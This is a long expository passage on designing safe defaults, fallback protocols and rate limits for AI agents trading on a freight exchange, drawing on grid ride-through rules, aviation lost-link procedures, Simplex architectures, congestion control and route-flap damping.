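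Data centres in the area switched to backup power, and about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid. Batteries can bridge a short dip and return the load to the grid almost immediately. But many data centres were also set to move to their backup supply after repeated dips, typically three within a minute, and to stay there until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

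NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's automatic reconnection and the data centres' counting rule. Each was reasonable, because reconnecting restores most lines quickly and three dips in a minute are a good reason to doubt the grid's reliability. Like the two waiting times on the freight exchange, the two rules caused harm only in combination.

The default worked well for each data centre, since its computers kept running. But the grid was left with more power than it could use, so frequency and voltage rose. They stayed below dangerous levels, but operators had to intervene to lower the voltage. POWER Magazine observes that none of this appears as a problem in a data centre's own event log. A large load that returns all at once can also disturb the grid as much as its departure did, so NERC recommended that grid operators agree with large customers on how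 fast they may reconnect.

A larger event followed two years later, on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another line in northern Virginia out of service and 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid by default. This raised the voltage, which triggered the same default at other data centres and disconnected another 1,099 MW, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves, and restored the balance within nine minutes.

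### Requiring agents to ride through

Ride-through means staying connected and continuing to work during a short disturbance. A ride-through rule specifies which disturbances a device must tolerate and for how long. In continental Europe, for example, new small generators must be able to stay connected at grid frequencies between 47.5 Hz and 51.5 Hz, which removes the reason for a cut-off at 50.2 Hz.

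NERC's 2026 measures on data centres still leave ride-through largely voluntary. In May, its *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) asked the owners of power lines to work with data centres on improving ride-through as far as the equipment allows, but companies face no penalty for ignoring this request. On 16 July, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of the year. In October, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the drafts covered computing loads of 50 MW or more. But PJM expects this first set to contain no minimum requirements for ride-through, which should follow in 2027.

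PJM (2026) announced in November that, instead of waiting, it had asked FERC to approve its own ride-through requirements from 16 January 2027. New data centres of at least 50 MW would have to meet them before connecting, and existing ones would have a year to comply. Patel (2026) confirmed on 2 December, in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, that NERC had also submitted its proposal. Binding rules will therefore have taken at least two and a half years from the 2024 event, even though a detailed account of it was published six months afterwards.

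Ride-through is difficult partly because it puts the risk on whoever stays connected. A data centre that tolerates a deeper dip accepts some danger to its equipment for the sake of the grid, while one that disconnects early benefits from the others staying connected. Companies with agents on an exchange likewise each have a reason to set their own agent to withdraw first. A rule that applies to everyone removes that advantage. Germany made its solar panel retrofit easier to accept by charging electricity customers instead of the panels' owners, although owners who refused to cooperate could lose the subsidised price for their power.

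Ride-through can also be taken too far. A solar panel that never disconnects may keep supplying power to a street that has been cut off from the grid, and an agent that never doubts its partner may keep paying a carrier that no longer exists. The aim is to ignore routine disturbances but still respond to those that last.

Rules that count failures need particular care because a short outage can trigger them in every agent at once. Each freight agent normally sends one request every 15 seconds, so if agents went into their default after three unanswered requests, a 45-second outage would be enough to trigger it in all 200. If the exchange sometimes takes 60 seconds to reply, a better rule would be for each agent to keep sending requests at its normal rate through two minutes of silence.

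### A default for the freight agents

Suppose confirmations stop and don't resume within two minutes. If all 200 agents then released their reservations at once, the 1,000 releases would occupy the exchange at full capacity for half a minute. The default would cause a worse problem if confirmations resumed ten minutes later and every agent asked two carriers to replace each reservation, because those requests would repeat the storm's overload.

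If the agents spread their releases at random over 30 minutes, about 33 arrive per minute, which adds only 4% to normal traffic. Spreading also gives the exchange time to recover. If it recovers after ten minutes, the agents will have released only about 333 reservations and can cancel the remaining releases. Replacing those 333 would take 667 requests. Even if these all arrived in the same minute, they would bring total traffic to about 1,470 requests, well within the exchange's capacity.

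Each reservation should have its own random delay. If an agent draws one delay and releases all five of its reservations together, the average is still 33 releases a minute, but a minute with 60 would be quite normal. Ordinary software should generate the delays, because language models asked for a random number tend to pick certain numbers more often, and agents on the same model would tend to pick the same ones. Companies also have a reason to cheat, since the agent with the longest delay keeps its trucks longest. If they all chose 30 minutes, the 1,000 releases would again arrive together. The exchange could prevent this by calculating each delay from the reservation's number, using a method anyone can check.

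The agents could also hold their reservations and send nothing. Traffic from all 200 agents would then fall to zero, and any overload would clear. That drop would be dangerous on a power grid, where supply and demand have to match every second, but not on an exchange. But 1,000 trucks would stay booked, whether or not anyone still needed them. If the closed port has made 600 of the reservations useless, holding them for eight hours wastes 4,800 truck-hours while other customers look for transport.

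| Default | One agent does it | All 200 do it at once | It lasts eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release immediately | Five loads lose their trucks | 1,000 releases together, then a rush to rebook | 1,000 loads have no truck |
| Release at random over 30 minutes | Five loads lose their trucks, unless confirmations return first | About 33 releases a minute | 1,000 loads have no truck |
| Hold everything and send nothing | Harmless | No traffic, but 1,000 trucks stay booked | 600 trucks stand idle |
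| Hold for an hour, then release unneeded trucks at random over 30 minutes | Harmless | No traffic for an hour, then about 20 releases a minute | The 400 useful bookings remain |

The last option combines the strengths of holding and releasing. Without the exchange, an agent can still tell that its own load no longer goes through the closed port, so it can identify the useless reservations. The 600 trucks would be idle for an hour and a quarter on average, which wastes 750 truck-hours instead of 4,800. The one-hour limit is a guess, and the right limit depends on how soon the trucks are due to leave. A reservation for a departure in 20 minutes needs a shorter limit than one for the next day.

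The default also needs a rule for how it ends. For small generators, ENTSO-E recommends waiting until the frequency has been stable for one to five minutes, then increasing output by no more than 20% of the maximum per minute. Freight agents could likewise wait for five minutes of normal confirmations, then return to their usual 800 requests a minute in five steps of 160. They should also discard outdated requests. If they saved every request they would normally have sent during an hour of silence, they would return with 48,000, and the exchange would need 40 minutes at full capacity to clear them alongside its normal traffic.

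## Writing fallback protocols for partners that behave unexpectedly

A safe default specifies what an agent should do, but its partners may not know the agent is following it. Suppose a freight agent stops hearing from a carrier, keeps its truck reservation and sends no messages. The carrier can't tell whether the agent still wants the truck, has crashed or has booked elsewhere, so it may give the truck to another customer. Under a fallback protocol, both sides know beforehand what each will do.

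A fallback protocol has five parts. The first is a sign that a partner is not behaving as the agent expected, such as silence or an odd answer. A carrier might, for example, accept and cancel the same load three times. The agent then waits, in case the trouble passes. If it doesn't, the agent carries out the fallback and tells others that it has done so. Finally, the protocol sets conditions for returning to normal dealings.

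### The rule for a silent pilot

The best model comes from aviation. Pilots flying on instruments, for instance in cloud, rely on controllers' radio instructions to keep them apart from other aircraft. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *IFR operations* (14 CFR 91.185) sets out what they must do if the radio fails. A pilot who can see well enough to fly visually does so and lands as soon as practicable. In cloud, the pilot continues under fixed rules for route, altitude and time of descent.

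The pilot flies the route controllers last assigned. If they were giving the pilot headings towards a point, the pilot flies straight to it. If controllers hadn't assigned a route, the pilot takes the one they said to expect or, if they gave none, the one in the flight plan.

The pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the one controllers last assigned, the one they said to expect, and the minimum for instrument flight on that stretch of the route. For example, suppose controllers have assigned 7,000 feet and mentioned nothing higher, and the route crosses mountains where the minimum is 9,000. The pilot climbs to 9,000 feet for the mountains and then returns to 7,000.

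The descent also has a set time. If the clearance ends where an approach to landing begins, the pilot starts down as close as possible to the time controllers gave for further clearance. If they gave no time, the pilot uses the arrival time calculated from the flight plan. A flight that left at 10:00 with a planned duration of 90 minutes starts its descent at about 11:30, even if a tailwind has brought it to that point by 11:15.

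A pilot with a dead radio may circle for a quarter of an hour because descending early would surprise the controllers. They can work out the whole flight because both sides already have the last clearance, the flight plan and the published minimum altitudes. According to the FAA's *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, controllers handle a silent aircraft on the assumption that its pilot is following the rule for radio failure. They can then keep other traffic out of its way without talking to the pilot.

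Air traffic controllers also prepare for lost radio contact by telling pilots what to expect next. A freight exchange could similarly add a line to every confirmation, such as "if you hear nothing more, this truck is yours until 16:00".

A pilot who loses radio contact tries the last frequency and other ground stations, all at once if possible, and sets the transponder, the device that answers radar, to code 7600. The rule doesn't specify how many seconds the pilot should wait. Controllers meanwhile transmit clearances by any available means, which the FAA says include the voice channel of navigation beacons. A pilot who reaches another ground station reports the aircraft's position, altitude and last assigned frequency, then asks for a new clearance. Two agents that regain contact should likewise compare records before resuming, since either may have acted in the meantime.

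The FAA concedes that no rule can cover every situation, and it expects pilots to use good judgement when the rule doesn't apply. A pilot may even break the rule in an emergency. But partners can no longer predict an agent that improvises, so a protocol for agents should limit exceptions to named cases.

The two sides may also disagree about what they last agreed. If the radio fails just as a controller assigns a new altitude, the controller can't know whether the pilot heard it. Acknowledgements reduce this doubt but can't remove it, because the last acknowledgement may also get lost. A protocol should therefore treat only acknowledged messages as agreed, and its fallback should do little harm if the two records differ by one message.

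### Drones that lose their link

A drone's pilot controls it from the ground over a radio link. If the link fails, the drone follows a route its operator programmed beforehand. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* explains that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made drones harder for air traffic controllers to predict.

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) reserved a separate transponder code, 7400, for such drones, though some types, including the Global Hawk, continued to send the pilots' code. Each drone's procedure had to include at least a route, altitudes, points where the drone would circle, a communications plan and places to end the flight deliberately if recovery was not feasible. This standardised what each procedure had to cover but not what the drone would do, so controllers still had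 to look up each drone's behaviour. The FAA therefore wanted the procedure at their desks in its simplest form.

Controllers also need time to react. FAA researchers who studied lost links suggested that controllers should be told of one within two minutes, and that the drone should not turn for at least four minutes after they receive its route. A drone would fly straight for up to six minutes, or about 18 km at 100 knots. A more recent industry document, DO-400, covers every phase of flight from taxiing to landing. Unmanned Airspace quotes a contributor as saying that the group worked to make the drone's behaviour appear predictable to other pilots and to controllers.

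AI agents resemble drones more than pilots in this respect, because each company brings its own program. It is simpler for the ten companies and the carriers to share one fallback rule. If each company registered a different one with the exchange, a carrier would have to look up the right one during a storm. The following version of the rule is for a single carrier that falls silent while the exchange still works.

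| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sign | The carrier hasn't answered a request within 60 seconds |
| Wait | One more minute, during which the agent tries the carrier's direct line once |
| Fallback | The last booking that both sides acknowledged stands until its expiry time, then lapses |
| Notice | The agent posts the booking number and the word "fallback" on the exchange |
| Return | Both sides compare their lists of bookings and resume once the lists match; if they don't match, a person decides |

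The fallback has to pass the same tests as any safe default, including a test of what happens if all 200 agents use it at once. They could send 1,000 notices, so each agent should combine its notices into one message.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

A fallback is useless if it starts too late. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for control systems, pairs a simple, verified controller with a more capable one that nobody can fully verify. A verified decision module switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover.

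*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast but unverified program can rearrange the items in a list but can't add, remove or alter them. A checker then tests whether the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, even if the fast program is faulty. Similarly, the Boeing 777's sophisticated normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that a secondary controller, which uses methods from the older 747, can handle.

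The capable controller may also be a human. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fainted during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains why such a system must act before a limit is broken. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

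A freight agent's fallback protocol can be simple. Suppose a load must leave at 18:00, and a contract carrier with a fixed price always needs 90 minutes to send a truck. The language model may bargain with other carriers until 16:30 at the latest. Ordinary software checks the clock every five minutes and takes over if less than five minutes remain before that deadline, because the next check might come too late. It then books the contract carrier, without having to determine whether the other carriers were slow, deceptive or broken.

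Returning control to the model needs a stricter condition than switching to the fallback, or control may pass back and forth between them. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020), an agent switches to its simple controller if it could become unrecoverable within one time step, but switches back only when it is safe for several time steps. If the freight software required three times as much spare time for switching back, it would return control to the model only with more than 15 minutes to spare, for instance because the customer had postponed the load. Other systems stay in fallback until a human resets them.

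Simplex is attractive for language models because its safety proof doesn't depend on understanding the model. But someone must be able to define which states are recoverable, which is easy for deadlines and spending limits and hard for a negotiation in which the model might reveal a secret or make an ambiguous promise. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers it an open question how to adapt Simplex to such agents, since they fail by reasoning badly and ignoring protocols, not through broken hardware.

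The design by Mehmood and colleagues extends Simplex to many agents, each with its own pair of controllers. When safety depends on two neighbours, such as two robots that must keep a gap between them, each is responsible for half of the requirement. The group is then provably safe, but only if every agent follows the design, which an agent can't count on when dealing with a stranger's software.

### Keeping a safe distance from a partner

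Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces knowledge of the partner's software with an assumption about its behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the company Mobileye for cars that share the road with human drivers. For a car following another, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

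or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes the time ρ to respond and may accelerate by up to a before it does. After that it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking that it assumes of the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response takes 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The safe gap is therefore about 40 metres.

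When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within half a second and then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than the assumed limit of 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops five metres sooner, and a rear car that had kept exactly the minimum gap may hit it.

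A more cautious designer could assume that the front car might stop instantly, which removes the last term and increases the gap to 65 metres. With cars five metres long, a lane would then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the limits, so that everyone can make the same reasonable assumptions about everyone else.

On the freight exchange, the corresponding limit might bar carriers from canceling less than two hours before departure. An agent that needs 10 minutes to notice a cancellation and 90 to get the contract carrier's truck would then have 20 minutes to spare. Without the limit, it could protect itself only by paying for a second truck every time.

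RSS also handles many partners at once. A car calculates its acceleration limit for each neighbouring car and obeys the strictest one. This works because the rules never require opposite actions. If a front car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. Designers of fallback protocols should look for the same kind of contradiction, such as a duty to hold a truck for one partner and release it for another.

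### Guarding against the worst or following a convention

An agent could also assume no limits on what its partner might do and choose the action whose worst possible result is the least bad. Game theorists call this maximin. Its drawback is that two agents that could have relied on each other both accept worse results in exchange for protection they didn't need.

Suppose two companies each have half a truckload for the same city and have agreed to share a truck. An hour before departure, their agents lose contact. Under a convention like the pilots' rule, each sends its load to the shared truck as last agreed. Each could instead book a smaller truck of its own. Sharing earns each company €400 and going separately earns €200, but a load that arrives alone at the shared truck misses its delivery and earns nothing.

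| | Partner follows the convention | Partner books its own truck |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the convention | €400 each | Agent €0, partner €200 |
| Agent books its own truck | Agent €200, partner €0 | €200 each |

The maximin choice is a separate truck, which guarantees €200. Following the convention is better on average if the partner also follows it more than half the time. It earns an average of €360 with a partner that is 90% reliable. But if the load is medicine that would spoil, and missing the delivery costs €4,000, the partner must be more than 95% reliable for the convention to be the better choice on average.

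Maximin therefore suits dealings with strangers and losses that a company couldn't survive. For ordinary losses, companies gain more by making the convention reliable, through tests that agents must pass before joining the exchange or penalties for ignoring the convention. RSS lies between the two approaches because it prepares for the worst behaviour within agreed limits.

### Agreeing on how bargaining may fail

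A convention is harder to establish when partners want different things, but they may still be able to agree beforehand on a less harmful way for their bargaining to fail. Such an agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and can leave someone better off, no matter how they would otherwise have bargained.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. One owner values slot 1 at 3 points and slot 2 at 1 point, and the other values them the opposite way. Slot 3 is worth 1 point to each. If the assistants choose different slots, which can easily happen if each expects the other to give in, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. The remedy is to agree to use slot 3 whenever the choices differ. Neither side has to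 accept the other's idea of a fair deal, and neither gets less than it would have got by giving in.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that want the same desert and each leave the decision to a commission. If both commissions send an army, each country loses 3 points in the war. The countries instead tell their commissions to send only unarmed leaders, but to treat a clash between leaders as if each country lost 3 points. The commissions face the same choices and apparent payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash now actually gives each country 1 point.

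In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. The chance of a clash is then 1 in 16, and the agreement raises each country's average from 0.75 points to 1. The countries would benefit at any other frequency too, so they don't need to predict what their commissions will do. Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one. Otherwise, an army could march in against an unarmed leader.

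The main objection to fallbacks is that making failure less harmful tempts the parties to demand more. In the meeting example without slot 3 as a fallback, there is an equilibrium in which each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot three-quarters of the time, and each owner averages 0.75 points. If the assistants add the fallback and keep their demands the same, the average rises to 1.375. But with the fallback, insisting never earns an owner fewer points than giving in. If both assistants always insist, they always meet in slot 3, and the average falls to 1.

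The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, proposes that an agent should make the same demands it would have made if its partner had refused the agreement. Compliance is difficult to check. The proofs by DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each program can read the other's code, which rival companies would rarely allow. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead considers promises that others can verify afterwards.

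Parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. For *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Improvements were much more common and more valuable when the players could pay each other, but payments tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement. Agents have no time to resolve that disagreement in a crisis, so their owners should choose an improvement beforehand. For instance, the freight companies might agree that if two agents block the same truck for five minutes, the exchange draws lots. Ordinary software should carry out the draw, since the Center on Long-Term Risk has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about such agreements.

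### When the partner has done nothing wrong

Any sign of trouble will sometimes flag a partner that is working normally. If each of the 200 freight agents has 50 dealings an hour, a sign that is wrong in 0.1% of those 10,000 dealings causes ten needless fallbacks an hour. If there is also one real failure an hour among all the agents, about ten out of eleven fallbacks are needless.

Requiring a second sign of failure greatly reduces needless fallbacks if the two signs are independent. Suppose an agent falls back only when a carrier is silent on the exchange and also fails to answer on its direct line, and each sign is a false alarm in 0.1% of dealings. Both will be false alarms in one dealing in a million, or one needless fallback every 100 hours at 10,000 dealings an hour. But the agent will also miss more real failures. If each sign catches 95% of them, the two together catch only about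 90%.

In practice, signs are seldom fully independent. One broken cable, for example, can silence both lines. If the second sign is wrong in a tenth of the cases where the first is wrong, there is still one needless fallback an hour, a hundred times the rate calculated for independent signs. Two copies of the same language model judging a partner's behaviour would have a similar weakness. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault shared by all identical copies, and the usual defence is to use different designs.

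How many signs to require depends on how much harm each error would do. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, which can reopen needlessly without much harm, with the system that saved the F-16. During its development, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and used the results to set how late the system should act. Similarly, a freight agent could stop making new bookings with a carrier after one sign, since doing so needlessly would do little harm, but give up a truck it has already booked only after two.

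Needless fallbacks can also spread. An agent that goes quiet looks like a failed partner to everyone it deals with, and they may start their own fallbacks. If each fallback causes 0.5 more on average, the original 10 an hour become 20. If each causes 0.9 more, they become 100, and if each causes one or more, the number keeps growing until something stops it. The notice reduces how many more each fallback causes, because a carrier that knows an agent is in fallback and still wants the carrier's truck has no reason to suspect that the agent has failed. The agent should post the notice on a different channel from the one that seems to have failed.

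## Setting rate limits before normal traffic is known

Unlike a safe default or a fallback protocol, a rate limit is always on, so its designers have to decide beforehand how much activity is too much. On an established service, they would set the limit somewhat above the normal peak in past traffic, but a new exchange between agents has no past traffic to use.

Before launch, engineers can also work out the exchange's capacity and the most requests an agent could legitimately need. They can find the capacity by loading a test copy until it fails, as Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends. For the freight exchange, it is ten requests a minute per agent. In the storm, an agent could need up to 14 a minute, its usual four plus ten to replace its reservations. Because this exceeds the exchange's capacity, any safe limit will make some agents wait.

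### Token buckets

Engineers usually build a rate limit as a token bucket. (These tokens are unrelated to the text tokens that language models process.) Each agent has a bucket that holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. Every request uses one token, and an agent with an empty bucket has to wait. In any t minutes, an agent can therefore send at most b + rt requests.

Suppose each freight agent gains eight tokens a minute and can save up to 20. In the long run the agents can send 1,600 requests a minute, which is within the exchange's capacity. But on a quiet day each agent sends only four a minute, so every bucket is full when the storm arrives. The agents can then send 4,000 requests at once, which is two minutes of capacity. If each agent keeps sending eight a minute after that, the exchange reduces its backlog by only 400 a minute and needs ten minutes to clear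 it.

This limit would also take effect late in the storm described earlier, in which each unanswered request led to three new ones. Each agent tried to send 14 requests in the first minute and 16 in the second, and its saved tokens would cover both. The tokens would run out in the third minute, reducing that minute's traffic from 4,400 requests to 2,800 and the fourth minute's from 8,000 to 1,600.

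With a burst allowance of two instead of 20, the agents could never send more than 2,000 requests in a minute, but an agent replacing five reservations would need about two minutes to send its requests. Such caution is necessary because a storm affects all 200 agents and can make them busy at the same moment, which would rarely happen if they were independent. Hadfield and Koh (2025) also point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that copies of the same agent make correlated mistakes, which don't average out.

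### Backoff and jitter

A rate limit doesn't specify when an agent should retry a failed request. With exponential backoff, the agent doubles its wait after each failure, for example from one minute to two, four and eight. During an hour-long outage, this agent would retry five times, after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes, while an agent that retried every minute would make about 60 attempts.

Designers usually cap the wait between retries so that it doesn't grow to days. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns that under a cap, all clients eventually retry at the capped rate during a long outage, so Amazon also limits the number of attempts.

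Backoff doesn't separate agents whose requests failed at the same moment. If 800 requests fail together and all come back exactly a minute later, they collide again. The exchange can process about 33 requests a second, so the retries alone would occupy it for 24 seconds. Jitter, a random addition to each wait, spreads them out. If the 800 retries are spread over a minute, about 13 arrive each second. Normal traffic adds another 13 a second, for a total of about 27, which the exchange can handle.

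tianpan.co's *The thundering herd behind your 429s* (2026) recounts that in simulations at Amazon's cloud business, backoff without jitter did so badly that it had no place in the comparison charts. The best version chose each wait at random between zero and the current maximum. First attempts need jitter too, since agents that all check prices on the hour collide without any failure. For scheduled work, Amazon gives each machine a delay that stays the same every time. An overload then recurs in a pattern, which makes the cause easier to find.

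### How retries multiply

Software often consists of layers that call one another, and each layer may have its own rule for retrying. Google calculates that if three layers each make up to four attempts, one request can turn into 64 attempts (4 × 4 × 4). In Amazon's example, five layers with three attempts each turn one request into 243 attempts.

In a freight agent, the layers might be a network library, the booking tool that uses it, and the language model, which can retry after reading an error message. Developers can look up the number of attempts in the first two layers, but the model's number may vary each time. If the 800 requests that failed in the storm's first minute each became 64, the exchange would receive 51,200, or almost 26 minutes of work. Developers can create this problem without noticing. Several popular programs for calling language models already retry with backoff and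 jitter, according to tianpan.co, and teams then add their own cruder retry loop.

The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry. But even one retry per failure is dangerous if new requests alone exceed capacity. In Google's example, a server that can answer 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. The 100 failed requests return a second later along with 10,100 new ones, so the load rises to 10,200, then 10,300, and so on.

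A retry budget stops this growth. Conference slides published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, suggest capping retries at 10% of outgoing requests, which limits the extra traffic to a ninth of the new requests. The IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* uses a limit of 2%, so a service that sends 5,000 requests a second adds at most 100 retries a second during an outage.

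A retry budget delays recovery from short failures. At 800 new requests a minute, a 10% budget allows 89 retries a minute, so the storm's 800 failed requests would take nine minutes to go through. The exchange could have handled all of them in the next minute.

### A limit for the whole population

If N agents may each send r requests a minute and the exchange can process C, individual limits are safe only if N × r is no more than C. A limit of eight is safe for 200 agents, but 260 agents could send 2,080 requests a minute, which is more than the exchange can process. Growth can therefore make a limit unsafe, as it did with Germany's rule for solar panels. A company can also register one agent under several names to get several allowances.

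A limit low enough to be safe when every agent is busy is needlessly strict when only a few are. Suppose a road closure affects only ten agents. The other 190 send 760 requests a minute, which leaves capacity for 1,240, or 124 for each of the ten. An individual limit of eight would make those ten wait while most of the exchange's capacity went unused. No single value of r suits both cases, because the highest safe limit is ten in the storm and 124 during the road closure.

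The exchange can solve this with a second bucket, shared by all agents, that refills at 2,000 tokens a minute. Individual limits can then be high, say 40 requests a minute, because the shared bucket protects the exchange when many agents are busy. Individual limits are still necessary because a single runaway agent could otherwise empty the shared bucket. With a limit of 40, it can take at most 2% of the refill. A limit for each company removes the advantage of registering extra agents.

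The exchange has to enforce the shared limit, because no company can see the total. Reid and colleagues also argue that voluntary restraint fails, since companies that hold back lose out to those that don't. They want to keep the thresholds secret so that agents can't exploit them. The exchange can still tell agents in every refusal how long to wait, without revealing what triggered it.

Google's *Handling Overload* notes that refusing a simple request can take almost as much work as answering it. If a refusal took the exchange a quarter as much work as an answer, refusing 8,000 requests a minute would use its entire capacity, and nobody would get a truck. The agents' own software should therefore hold back requests that the exchange is likely to refuse.

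Designers also have to choose what to count. Microsoft warns that the number of requests is no longer the main cause of overload in AI workloads. One request to compare 500 offers may take more work than 100 simple bookings, so the limiter should deduct more tokens for it.

### Who goes first

When demand exceeds the shared limit, the exchange has to choose whom to serve. Google's internal software marks each request with one of four levels of importance, and an overloaded server rejects the lowest level first, according to the engineering handbook chapter *Graceful Degradation*. Netflix lets requests that a user has just made take capacity from less important traffic, as described in InfoQ's *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*.

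The freight exchange should process cancellations first because they free trucks for others. Suppose the storm's 2,800 requests consist of 400 cancellations, 900 bookings for loads that leave within two hours, 1,000 later bookings and 500 price comparisons. The exchange would process all the cancellations and urgent bookings, along with 700 of the later bookings. It would refuse the other 300 and every price comparison.

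Google and Netflix each assign priorities within their own systems, but rival freight companies would all have a reason to call their requests urgent. The exchange should therefore rank requests by facts it can check, such as the departure time in the booking, and treat a false departure time as a breach of its rules. Within a rank, it could serve companies in turn.

How long a request has waited also matters. If agents give up after 30 seconds, answering a request that has waited for 40 wastes capacity. Google suggests that an overloaded server can answer the newest requests first, because the senders of the oldest ones have probably stopped waiting.

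### The congestion collapse of 1986

All these limits depend on someone knowing the exchange's capacity. A computer on the internet usually doesn't know how much data the path to another computer can carry, and in the 1980s this nearly made the network unusable. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes the first of a series of collapses, in October 1986, when data between the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40.

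Computers were resending data too soon. Each calculated how long to wait for an acknowledgement before resending a packet, but the usual calculation worked only at loads up to about 30% of the network's capacity. Under heavier load, computers resent packets that were merely late, and the duplicates delayed everything further. Jacobson recorded one connection that used only 35% of the available bandwidth for useful data and sent some of it five times.

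His remedy included exponential backoff and a waiting time that accounted for variation in reply times. New connections began with a single packet. Each sender also adjusted the amount of data it had in transit, halving it when a packet went missing and otherwise adding about one packet per round trip. The increase is slower than the decrease because a network overloads easily and recovers slowly, so guessing too high does more harm than guessing too low.

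Freight agents could use the same rule, each halving its rate when requests go unanswered and otherwise raising it by one request each minute. In the storm, each agent would drop from 14 requests to seven, then climb to 11 over the next four minutes. Total traffic would fall from 2,800 to 1,400, rise to 2,200 and then halve again. Provided they all notice the failures, the agents would stay near the exchange's capacity without knowing what that capacity is. If half the exchange's servers broke down, the agents would slow down further, while a fixed limit of eight would still allow 1,600 requests when the exchange could handle only 1,000.

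Missing replies are a late signal, however. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes how, in 1994, researchers began using growing delays as an earlier signal. A freight agent could slow down when replies take 20 seconds instead of two, before the exchange drops anything.

ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* calls Jacobson's method the solution still in use today. But he designed it after a collapse, with measurements of what had gone wrong, and he could put it directly into the Berkeley version of Unix. Nobody can update all the freight agents like that, and an agent that never slows down gains whatever capacity the others give up, so the exchange would still need its own limits.

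### Route-flap damping and its defaults

Engineers set the thresholds for another internet safeguard far too strictly, as later measurements showed. Networks exchange information about which destinations they can reach. If a faulty line keeps failing and recovering, its route "flaps", and routers across the internet have to process every change. In the early 1990s this work sometimes crashed them.

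Route-flap damping, developed in 1993, makes routers temporarily ignore unstable routes. Cisco's default settings, listed in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014), give a route 1,000 penalty points when it disappears and 500 when its path changes. The points halve every 15 minutes. If a route's total rises above 2,000, the router ignores the route until the total falls to 750.

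These settings penalized healthy routes. When a route disappears, routers try the remaining paths one after another and announce each change. A network further away might see three path changes and then a withdrawal, which adds up to 2,500 points. It would then ignore the route for 26 minutes, even if the line was restored after one minute. Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping*, cite a case in which one withdrawal produced 41 events a few networks away. Well-connected destinations were affected most because routers had more paths to try.

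Many internet providers had switched on the default damping settings without thinking, according to AfNOG's *Route Flap Damping History*. In May 2006, Smith and Panigl's RIPE-378, named after the European network operators' forum that issued it, advised against damping altogether. Routers had become fast enough to cope with most flapping, so damping now did more harm than the flapping itself.

Measurements then made it possible to choose better thresholds. Bush, Pelsser and colleagues (2013) reported in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (RIPE-580) that 3% of routes caused 36% of the updates. They recommended a threshold of at least 6,000.

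| Threshold | Routes suppressed at some point | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 4.2% | 26% |
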